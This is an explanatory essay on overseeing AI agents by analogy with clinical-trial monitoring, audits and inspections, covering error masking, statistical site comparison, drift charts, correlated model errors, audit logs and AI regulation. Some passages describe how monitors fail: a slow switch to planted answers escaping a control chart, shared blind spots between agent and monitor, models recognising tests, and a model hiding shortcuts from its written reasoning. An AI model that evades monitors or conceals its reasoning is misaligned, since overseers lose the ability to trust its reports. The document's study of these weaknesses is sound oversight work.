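A good reviewer's corrections make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent gets 80 out of 100 pieces of work right, and its reviewer catches and corrects 90% of its errors. The reviewer fixes 18 of the other 20 pieces, so the company delivers 98 correct ones. A manager who sees only this figure may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, but without one the error rate would rise from 2% to 20%.

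Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this effect masking. If r is the agent's uncorrected accuracy and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, then:

delivered accuracy = r + (1 − r) × c

Azevedo argues that an agent's freedom should depend on r, because the delivered accuracy reflects both the agent's ability and the reviewer's diligence. An agent that is right 98% of the time without help would deliver the same quality as the one in the example, but only the more accurate agent could safely work alone on routine tasks.

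A deployer can also use the equation to work out how much of the agent's work to review. If the reviewer checks only a share s of the work, the second term becomes (1 − r) × c × s. Reaching 95% accuracy with the 80% agent requires s to be at least 0.15 ÷ 0.18, so the reviewer would have to check about 83% of the work. Checking everything would yield only 98%, so to reach 99% the deployer would have to find a better agent or a better reviewer, or give the agent easier work.

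Masking can build up in a chain of agents because each agent works from material that someone else has already corrected. The final result may look fine even though most of the agents are weak. In Azevedo's simulation of a five-agent chain, delivered accuracy was 1.77 times the uncorrected accuracy at the first stage and 2.20 times at the last. The advice is to improve the earliest stage first, because every later stage depends on it.

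To measure r, the deployer has to save the agent's original answer before the reviewer changes it. Even then, it sees only the errors that the reviewer noticed. In the example, the log would contain 18 corrections in 100 pieces of work, so the deployer would estimate the agent's accuracy at 82% instead of 80%. If a careless reviewer caught only half the errors, the estimate would be 90%. A second person therefore needs to check a random sample independently. ADAMON's auditors checked the monitors' work this way. In 970 cases where monitors had reported no problem with a patient's consent, the auditors found a problem in 76 (7.8%).

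Azevedo also estimates how long an agent can work before someone needs to step in. The estimate is the margin between the quality the system can achieve and the quality the deployer requires, divided by the rate at which quality declines. In a partly reconstructed software project, a margin of 6.4 percentage points and a decline of 1.2 points per period gave about 5.3 periods. In simulations, this method overestimated the time by about 20%, so a cautious deployer would intervene sooner.

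The simulations rest on the same assumptions as the equations and have not tested the theory on a working company. The assumption that c is fixed is particularly doubtful, because Passi and Singh expect people to pay less attention as an agent improves. Suppose the agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and the reviewer, now bored, catches half its errors instead of 90%. The accuracy of the work the company delivers would fall from 98% to 97.5%.

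The model also weights every error equally. It assigns less review to tasks that an agent nearly always gets right, because a reviewer would rarely find anything to correct. This makes sense for filing emails, but an agent that is right about deletions 99.9% of the time should still ask before it deletes a trial's records, because the one mistake in a thousand could destroy data that nobody can collect again.

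## Finding problems by comparing sites

If a nurse invents a blood-pressure reading and writes the same number in the hospital chart and the trial database, a monitor who compares the two will find that they match. Someone with the whole trial's data has a better chance of noticing, because people who invent readings tend to make them too similar. Sponsors therefore also use centralized monitoring, which means checking a trial's accumulated data for problems from one place, often by comparing sites statistically.

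### How one site stands out

The software can use nearly everything a trial collects, including the forms that sites fill in, laboratory results, patients' questionnaires and readings from wearable devices. It typically repeats the analysis at regular intervals, such as once a month. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, review 24 papers on the method. Many of the established tests are simple, and in the blood-pressure trial they might work like this:

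| What the software compares | Odd result at one site | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | Very few adverse events | Staff think they should report only serious ones |
| Variance | Readings barely change between visits | Someone copied or invented them |
| Final digits | Too many readings end in zero | Nurses round the numbers |
| Dates | Visits on Sundays, when the clinic is closed | Wrong or invented dates |
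| Correlations | Two measurements that rise together elsewhere are unrelated here | A faulty device, or invented values |

In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) also searched for patients whose measurements were all unusually close to the average. Few real patients are average on every measurement, but someone who makes up a patient is likely to choose values near the average for all of them.

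Suppose one site has 100 patients and has reported 3 adverse events. At the other sites' rate, 100 patients followed for the same time would have had 20. If events happen independently at that rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 3 or fewer is:

e⁻²⁰ × (1 + 20 + 20²/2 + 20³/6) ≈ 0.0000032

That is about 3 in a million, so chance is a poor explanation. But the calculation assumes that every site has the same underlying rate, and real sites differ because their patients do. A mixed-effects model allows for this by treating a site's result as the trial's average, plus a departure particular to that site, plus variation among its patients. It estimates from the data how large such departures normally are. If the sites' true rates followed a gamma distribution (a common assumption) with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the probability of 3 or fewer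 events would be about 1 in 800, so the site would still look odd, but much less so.

The difference matters because the software runs many tests. With 20 sites and 50 tests at each, it makes 1,000 comparisons. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a normal site, about 50 alerts will appear even when nothing is wrong. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that a test flags a site only if its result has a probability below 5 in 100,000. The site with 3 adverse events would easily be flagged under the Poisson model but would not be flagged under the mixed-effects model.

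Small sites are harder to judge. A site with five patients would have one adverse event on average, and it has a 37% chance of reporting none even if its staff do everything right. Tiikkainen, Collin and Koneswarakantha (2026), in *Enhancing Data Quality in Clinical Trials*, found that roughly 20% of sites in the trials they studied had fewer than three patients. Using data from 15 completed trials, they shuffled the patients among sites to remove real differences, planted artificial faults at three sites, and tested how well an open-source tool found them. Comparing simple averages caught almost all the extreme faults but raised many false alarms. Mixed-effects scoring gave the best balance, though it caught fewer than half the faulty sites for two of the subtler kinds of fault.

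### From an alert to a visit

An alert doesn't show what went wrong, so someone who knows the trial has to review it. The team may close the alert at once if there is a simple explanation, for example that the site treats older patients. Otherwise the team questions the site or sends a monitor, who can concentrate on the odd result instead of checking everything.

In one skin-disease trial, the software flagged a site that seemed to be dispensing too little of the drug. The monitor checked how staff weighed it and whether the scale was accurate. The figures were wrong because staff had misunderstood what to report, and the errors stopped after the team dealt with this. The same site also showed a suspiciously high rate of patients responding to treatment because of a data entry error.

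*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened after alerts at 1,111 sites in 159 trials, run by 23 organizations using the same monitoring platform. The software combines a site's test results into one score, which rises as the site's data differ more from other sites' data. Between the first alert and the closing of the last one, the score improved at 83% of the sites. In two older trials without centralized monitoring, it improved at 56% (24 of 43 sites).

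The older trials are included for comparison because extreme scores tend to become less extreme on their own, an effect called regression to the mean. The comparison is weak because the 1,111 sites were ones where a team had decided that an alert deserved investigation, which had already excluded many sites with a harmless explanation. Nobody had screened the 43 comparison sites this way, and a site whose score is extreme only because its patients are older would not be expected to improve. A better score also means only that a site's data have become more like the other sites' data, which usually but not always makes them more accurate. All five authors work for CluePoints, a company that sells monitoring software, or own stock in it.

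### A fraud the software could have found earlier

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study ran from 1989 to 1995, with 7,040 patients at 60 sites. One site enrolled 438 patients, most of them real people with the disease being studied, but never gave them the trial drugs. The blood samples it sent in were mixtures of blood from a few people. A court later convicted the investigator.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, gave the trial's data to analysts who did not know which site was fraudulent, what it had done or how much of the data was affected. The software ran 838 tests at each site and flagged five of the 60. The fraudulent site ranked second. It had reported no minor adverse events at all, and its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied far too little. The site that ranked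 first had done nothing wrong and simply had older, sicker patients.

The analysts then repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database. The software would have flagged the site by May 1991, when the site had produced about 25% of its data. The trial's organizers began a detailed statistical check in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. The site had enrolled 205 patients by May 1991, so an alert then could have kept more than half of its 438 patients from enrolling with an investigator who would not treat them as promised.

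This is one trial, chosen because it contained a known fraud, and the analysts used data that others had already cleaned. Several authors worked for CluePoints. But another group found the same site with a simpler method that used only pre-treatment data, which makes the result more credible.

### What remains unproven

Sponsors have little evidence of how many problems the method misses. Fronc and colleagues classify the data used in 13 papers on established techniques. Only three of the papers used unaltered data from real trials with known fraud, and two of those used data from the stroke trial. Others used altered or simulated data, and invented faults may be easier to find than real ones. Fronc and colleagues did not try to establish whether centralized monitoring works better than visiting sites.

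Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, found only one controlled study designed in advance to test whether central data could direct monitors to the worst sites. That study flagged sites using preset warning thresholds instead of statistical comparisons. Monitors found serious problems at 37 of 42 flagged sites, but also at 34 of 42 unflagged sites. Problems with consent forms, which central data rarely reveal, explain much of this similarity. When these were excluded, monitors had found serious problems at 29 flagged sites and 19 unflagged ones. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method was yet reliable enough for wider use in deciding which sites to leave alone.

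The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, is more positive and states that centralized statistical monitoring has been shown to improve several indicators of data quality. Both views can be right. The method clearly helps find some problems, but the absence of an alert doesn't prove that a site is sound.

### Comparing agents, tasks and periods

A deployer has better data than a sponsor. A trial database contains what a nurse chose to record, whereas an agent's log can contain every document it opened, every tool it used and the time of each step, and can later serve as audit evidence. But Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents share a task, the information may be scattered among them, with no single record of what happened.

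The deployer can also avoid the problem of the older, sicker patients by assigning work to agents at random, which a sponsor can't do with patients and hospitals. Suppose the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial uses three different safety-report agents and gives each 1,000 reports chosen at random. Two of them each mark about 80 as serious, and the third marks 45. Since the reports are alike on average, the gap almost certainly comes from the agents or their setup, though it doesn't show which agents are right.

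Comparing one agent's work over time can reveal drift, a gradual change in how it behaves. Factories have long used control charts for this. A control chart raises an alarm when a new result is too many standard deviations from the average of a reference period. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such charts on simulated groups of agents that learned from one another. With a fixed reference period, ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. A reference period that moved forward with the agents mostly solved this, but it made slow changes harder to detect. The chart detected one agent's switch to giving planted answers when the switch took 10 rounds. When the same switch took 800 rounds, the limits drifted along with the agent and the chart mostly raised no alarm, while the other agents became steadily less accurate. Helm and colleagues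 suspect that any monitor faces this trade-off. A deployer could reduce it by keeping both kinds of chart and using the fixed one for test cases whose correct answers never change.

An agent's behavior can also change while its totals stay the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons. A safety-report agent could keep marking 8% of reports as serious but mark the wrong ones, so the deployer should also compare which kinds of report it marks and what it reads before deciding.

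A much cheaper check can show whether the vendor has changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model. They recorded the probability the model gave each possible start to its reply. Because these probabilities fluctuate a little, they used a statistical test to detect shifts in the averages. Over more than four months, they found, for example, 11 likely changes among one provider's 71 endpoints. Checking an endpoint hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The method requires access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on a popular gateway returned. It doesn't show whether a change matters, but a deployer can use it to decide when to rerun the test cases it used before putting the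 agent to work.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose the sponsor runs 20 copies of one agent, and the underlying model misreads a laboratory unit that some hospitals use. Each copy misses about 5% of serious reports, so comparing them reveals no outlier. Comparing time periods doesn't reveal the fault either if it was there from the first day.

Clinical trials have a milder version of this problem. In their reanalysis of the stroke trial, de Viron and colleagues acknowledge that the software may miss a fault that affects more than 20% of the data, such as when many sites misunderstand the protocol in the same way. Still, 60 hospitals have different staff, equipment and habits, so they don't share most of their mistakes. When copies of one model do the work, a fault can affect all of it at once.

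Using different models may not solve this, because they also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A deployer that picks the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

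*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

Forecasting studies also report high correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from three developers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found 0.75 among four Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen, a Chinese model family. These figures are harder to interpret because an unexpected event makes all sensible forecasters wrong at once.

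Variety helps with some work. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently by different people often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test inputs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average. When three programs voted, the average fell to 131, which is a useful improvement, but it would have been below one if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so clearer instructions might help as much as adding another model.

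### AI systems as monitors

An agent may produce too much work for people to read, so deployers increasingly use a second AI system to check it. The same correlation limits how much this helps. Suppose an agent misses 100 serious reports and a monitor catches 90% of such misses, leaving 10. If half of the misses come from a blind spot that the monitor shares, it catches none of those 50 and 45 of the other 50, so 55 get through.

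In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect by having nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model, from another company, 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favoritism, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct.

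It is less clear whether models also favor their own work because it is their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that most of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems disappeared after accounting for how well each judge could evaluate the answers, although some models still favored themselves on another test. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong leniency by judges toward models from their own family. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), however, reports that monitors judge the same action differently when it appears to be their own. A deployer can lower that risk by giving the monitor the agent's work in a fresh session and presenting it as someone else's.

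A preference that all the models share would be harder to remove. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own writing, but a large shared preference for text written by AI. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an AI judge ranked them far below GPT-5.2's. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that AI judges of legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained annotators. Adding more such judges would make a deployer more confident but no more accurate.

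### Comparing agents with something else

Agreement among agents is weak evidence that they are right, so a deployer needs checks that don't depend on it. The easiest is to set an acceptable range in advance, as trial sponsors do. If about 8% of reports in similar trials were serious and the 20 copies of the agent together mark only 3% as serious, the sponsor should investigate, even though no copy differs from the rest.

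Using a different model as the monitor is still worthwhile, and Reid and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluation. Models from different companies can make the same errors, so the deployer should test pairs on its own cases and choose by how many of the agent's errors the monitor catches. Some checks don't need a model. Ordinary software can convert laboratory units and compare the result with a limit, and it won't repeat a language model's misreading.

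Cases with known answers can expose a fault that every copy has. The sponsor could change the names and dates in 20 old reports of liver failure and mix them into each week's incoming reports. If all the copies miss the reports with the unusual unit, the software will record each miss because it compares their answers with the correct ones. The sponsor has to keep these cases out of the real safety database and replace them regularly. Models may also recognize the cases as tests, and the cases can reveal only the kinds of mistake that the old reports cover.

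For everything else, an AI monitor needs the same independent check as a human reviewer, in which people read a random sample that includes work it has passed. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of an agent's decisions, all of them wrong. A physician then reviews 300 of the cases it passed, without seeing either system's answer, and finds six more errors. That is 2% of the sample, so the agent's true error rate is probably closer to 3% and the monitor is catching only about a third of the mistakes, though an estimate based on six errors is rough.

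Such samples can also improve the monitor. *CAREBench* used human labels to weight the verdicts of three AI judges, which raised their agreement with people from 0.50 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain is small, and much disagreement remains for someone to resolve. In a safety report, the physician can often resolve it by asking the hospital for the original laboratory result, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the letter.

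## Records, audits and inspections

A physician can see a hospital's original laboratory result only if the hospital kept it and has agreed to show it. Clinical trial rules cover both record-keeping and access. They also distinguish monitors, auditors and inspectors, who may all read the same chart but work for different people and have different powers.

### Monitors, auditors and inspectors

Suppose the protocol of the blood-pressure trial calls for monthly liver tests, and a site in Spain keeps missing them. A monitor, who works for the sponsor or its CRO, notices three missing tests while the trial is running and asks the nurse to arrange them. An auditor also works for the sponsor but looks for faults in the process, and might find the same gap at four sites and trace it to a monitoring plan that never mentioned liver tests. An inspector works for a regulator and checks whether the site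 protected its participants and whether the regulator can trust the results.

Section 3.11.2 of ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) separates audits from routine monitoring because auditors also have to judge the monitoring. Auditors should have suitable training and experience and be independent of the trial or process they examine. They can be employees of the company, and many are. ICH doesn't call for an audit of every trial. The sponsor decides what to audit based on how much a regulator will rely on the trial, the number of participants, the trial's complexity and risk, and any problems already found.

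### The right to see the records

A sponsor has no public authority over a hospital or a laboratory, so it needs a contract. Under section 3.6.3(d), the sponsor should get investigators and, where applicable, service providers to accept its monitoring and audits, inspections by domestic and foreign regulators, and, where the law provides for it, review by the ethics committee. The agreement should include direct access to source records and facilities. The clause expressly covers service providers, so a laboratory can't give an auditor its own summary in place of the source records.

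US law, in section 312.58 of the eCFR, requires a sponsor to let FDA staff see, copy and verify any trial records at reasonable times, and to send them in if the agency asks in writing. A CRO that has taken over a sponsor's duties must do the same. Investigators have a similar duty but normally don't have to reveal patients' names. If an investigator fails to keep the required records or make them available, the sponsor must stop shipping the drug to that investigator, which in practice ends the trial at that site.

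The contract matters most where a regulator has no legal authority. An FDA inspector has no legal power over a hospital in Spain, but the hospital has agreed in its contract with the sponsor to admit foreign regulators. The hospital also has a practical reason to keep that promise, because the FDA can disregard results it cannot verify.

Access to records is of little use if they are missing or someone has altered them. ICH therefore defines "essential records" as those needed to assess later how a trial was conducted and whether its results are reliable. They include the agreements, the monitors' reports and each version of the protocol. Computer systems should keep an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped record of who entered or changed data, when, and where applicable why. If a nurse changes a reading from 165 to 145, both numbers stay in the system. Nobody should switch off the audit trail,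 and the system should also log who has access and how their permissions change. ICH adds that the sponsor shouldn't have exclusive control of the data that sites enter, because it could then change the data undetected.

US rules generally require sponsors to keep these records for two years after the FDA approves the drug, and the EU's clinical trials regulation requires 25 years after the trial ends. The EU AI Act's minimum for deployers' logs is much shorter, at six months. A job applicant who takes a year to find a lawyer may learn that the employer has already deleted the log, which is lawful unless another law required the employer to keep it.

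### How few sites inspectors visit

In September 2007, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The agency had about 200 inspectors, several of whom did this work part-time, for an estimated 350,000 sites. It also didn't have a complete list of the trials under way.

Inspection coverage has stayed low since then. The FDA has typically conducted several hundred inspections of investigators a year and roughly a hundred of sponsors and CROs combined. Maryanne Demasi reported in the *BMJ* in 2022 that the agency had inspected nine of the 153 sites in Pfizer's main COVID-19 vaccine trial before licensing the vaccine, and 10 of 99 in Moderna's.

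The FDA checks more of the important evidence than these shares suggest, because it tends to pick sites that enrolled many participants or whose results stand out, and it concentrates on trials that a company has submitted for approval. But the trial is usually over by then, so an inspection can keep a bad drug off the market but can't protect a participant who has already gone without liver tests.

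Even a small chance of inspection can change behavior. Sponsors audit their sites and contractors partly to find problems before an inspector does. If there were no chance of inspection, these audits would depend much more on sponsors' own sense of responsibility.

### Why sponsors' audit reports stay private

ICH advises regulators not to ask routinely for sponsors' audit reports, in order "to preserve the independence and value of the audit function", although regulators could learn a great deal from them. They may ask for a report in a particular case, when they have evidence or suspicion of serious noncompliance or during legal proceedings. The FDA has had a similar policy for decades, but it may ask a company to certify in writing that it carried out its audits.

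An auditor who expects the regulator to read the report has a reason to soften it, and the company has a reason to ask for a narrower audit next time. In a private report, the auditor can write that the safety database is a mess and name the manager who ignored two warnings. The rule protects only the report, so an inspector can still open the database and find the same problems.

Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Participants and their doctors never learn what the auditors found. A sponsor can receive the same alarming report two years in a row and do nothing, and the regulator will find out only if it inspects or has some reason for suspicion. The incentive argument for the rule is plausible but hard to test, since few people outside the company ever see the reports.

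AI companies are about to try something similar. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

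The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). There is no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired on the last day might wait a month for standards to audit against, whereas a clinical trial auditor starts with a published protocol and an international guideline.

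An AI company's audit resembles a sponsor's audit in that the company picks the auditor and its own board reads the result, but no inspector has the right to examine the same records. This makes the argument for keeping reports private to encourage candor much weaker, because a private report may be the only place where a serious problem appears. More people also depend on the AI company's audit. A sponsor audits a CRO mainly to inform itself, but thousands of customers use the same model and can't each send an auditor.

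Financial auditors compromise by publishing an opinion on a company's accounts and keeping their working papers private. An AI auditor could likewise publish what it examined, how much access the company gave it, which standards it applied and what it concluded, as well as any serious problem the company had left unresolved for more than, say, 90 days. The detailed findings, some of which could help an attacker, would go to the company, and to a regulator on request. ICH has a much more limited version of this, an audit certificate confirming that an audit took place, which sponsors provide where the law requires it.

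The ICH rule fits a deployer that audits its own agent better. A company would probably look harder for mistakes in its customer-service agent if the audit report stayed internal. But the people affected would need some way to get the records of their own cases.

### What an audit of an agent would cover

Suppose the safety-report agent has classified a case of liver failure as expected, and the sponsor's auditor wants to know why. The auditor would need records from several places:

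| Record | What the auditor could learn | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Which documents the agent opened, which tools it used, and when | The deployer, or the vendor if it hosts the agent |
| Model version | Whether this was the model the sponsor had tested | The vendor or developer |
| Instructions | Whether someone had told the agent to treat liver problems as expected | The deployer, though the vendor may add instructions that customers can't see |
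| Permissions | Whether the agent could open the drug's latest safety document | The deployer |
| Developer's testing records | Whether the developer already knew about this kind of mistake | The developer |

All of these records have to date from the time of the decision. If the deployer rewrote the agent's instructions in May, an auditor can't use the new text to explain what the agent did in March. Trial sponsors avoid this problem by keeping every version of the protocol, and a deployer can do the same with an agent's instructions at almost no cost.

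The agent must not be able to edit its own log, so ordinary software outside its control should write it. ICH's warning about exclusive control also applies to agent logs. If the vendor hosts the agent and has the only copy of the log, the deployer can't tell whether the log is complete. The deployer should receive its own copy as the work happens, before anyone knows which entries will matter.

The developer's testing records are the hardest to get. System cards report overall results, but an auditor would want to see the individual failures. Developers can reasonably refuse to hand over everything, since test records can reveal trade secrets, security weaknesses or other customers' data. It would often be enough for the sponsor to ask narrow questions, such as how often the model misread laboratory units in tests and whether the developer knows of any related defect. An independent auditor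 could check the answers against the records and tell the sponsor only whether they were accurate.

### The agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but vendors often pass on only a summary. A deployer who wants to use this reasoning as the "why" in an audit trail may therefore not have the original text.

A model's original written reasoning isn't fully reliable either. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty on a model's written reasoning made the model more likely to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Tools that read a model's internal activity directly don't yet solve the problem. Anthropic's interpretability team considers them not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026).

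An agent's written reasoning is more useful for raising suspicions than for dismissing them. A statement that it would skip the hospital's letter to save time gives the auditor a good lead. If the agent wrote that it had read the letter carefully, the auditor should check the action log to see whether it opened the file. People's explanations have the same weakness. A nurse may enter a false reason for changing 165 to 145, so the audit trail has to preserve the original number as well as the explanation.

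An auditor can also rerun an agent's decision, which is impossible with a nurse's. The auditor gives the same model version the same instructions, documents and settings, with the tools disconnected to prevent real-world effects. A single rerun shows little, because the answer can vary. Suppose the auditor runs the liver-failure case 200 times and the agent calls it expected in 60 of them. The agent makes this error about 30% of the time, give or take six percentage points, so the original error was not a rare event.

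The auditor then replaces the drug's safety document, which was out of date, with the current version. The agent now makes the mistake in only 4 of 200 runs. The outdated document explains most of the errors, and the sponsor knows what to fix. An exact replay gives the model no new hint that it is being tested, because it receives the same text as before, but an altered case might look more artificial.

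Replays work only if the deployer saved everything the agent saw, including search results and replies from other software. Even then, the agent may act differently the second time. If it asks for a document it didn't request originally, the recording contains no reply, so the auditor has to supply one and the run is no longer a pure replay. The vendor must also still offer the old model. Developers often withdraw models within a year or two of release, so a replay could become impossible decades before the retention period for a trial's paper records ends.

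### What contracts and laws provide now

Large AI vendors usually offer business customers a security certificate or an outside auditor's report instead of a visit. The common SOC 2 report covers areas such as how a company protects data and controls access to its systems, so a sponsor could not use it to judge whether a model can recognize liver failure.

Some European customers have stronger rights. Under the EU's data protection law, a firm that processes personal data for a customer must let the customer audit and inspect how it handles that data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to European financial firms since January 2025, goes further. When a bank relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. This requirement is very close to ICH's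 clause on service providers. A European bank that depends on an AI agent for such work can cite this act, but a hotel chain or a law firm can't because the act covers financial firms.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to hire an auditor or admit an inspector.

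That could change under California's proposed Assure Act. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Other governments may copy California's rules. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way the state carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

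The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to let independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act itself gives Europe something like an inspector for developers, because the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary through access to its source code. But the code concerns large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a sponsor whose agent misreads hospital letters would get little from it.

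### Inspection powers in the US federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which was law in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who should do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's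 MONITOR Act would require approval before release and leave the testing to independent verification organizations. Schiff had endorsed "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) before he introduced the bill. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent verifiers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

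Evaluators who work inside a company are more like the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at nuclear power plants than like FDA inspectors, who visit, copy records and leave. A resident can see how managers react when a test goes badly. But residents may grow too close to the people they watch, so the commission limits how long each can stay at one plant.

Testing a model also reveals less than the FDA can learn under section 312.58. A test can show that a model is dangerous today, but internal records might also show that the company knew about the danger before it released the model. To match the FDA's inspection powers, a federal law would have to give evaluators a right to inspect those records as well as test the model.

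Staffing may matter as much as legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to assess models before release would be effective only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, can keep up with the releases. It adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. This seems right. The FDA could never inspect 350,000 sites, but an agency could visit five companies every month. It would face the FDA's problem only if it also tried to inspect the many thousands of deployers.

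Private verifiers are also less reliable if the company they check chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, where the law required private pollution audits. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The conclusions of an audit of an AI developer are harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, but Congress could still prevent developers from choosing and paying their own auditors.

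One weaker proposal is a draft that Anthropic was sharing with lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says it would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development. But none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, so a California requirement for auditors could survive alongside them.

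### Small customers and large suppliers

All these bills concern the relationship between developers and the government. A deployer that wants to see a vendor's records has to bargain for them, much as a small biotech company must bargain with a large CRO. A biotech with a dozen employees may be one of the CRO's least important clients and may struggle to get the best staff or quick replies to its emails.

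A small sponsor has little trouble getting the right to audit a contract research organization (CRO). Every sponsor needs audit rights, regulators expect to find them in the contract, and a CRO that refused to admit auditors would soon have no clients. A small business that asks an AI developer for its testing records can't cite any comparable rule. The developer can refuse without losing much business, especially if its competitors refuse too.

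A deployer that runs the agent through its own software needs fewer records from the vendor. It already has the instructions and permissions, and it can log every input and action itself, so it depends on the vendor mainly for the model version and the testing records. If the model's weights are downloadable, the deployer can also keep an exact copy of the version it used and replay a decision years later. But it needs the staff and computers to run the model, and it still won't have the developer's tests. Neither approach helps an employer that uses a finished product such as Workday's, because the vendor stores nearly everything.

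Customers can also share audits. European banking guidelines allow several banks to audit a shared supplier jointly, and drug manufacturers share audits of their common ingredient suppliers. Ten hospitals that use the same AI vendor could hire one auditor and split the bill. The auditor could examine the model and the vendor's procedures once, but each hospital would still have to check its own instructions and permissions.
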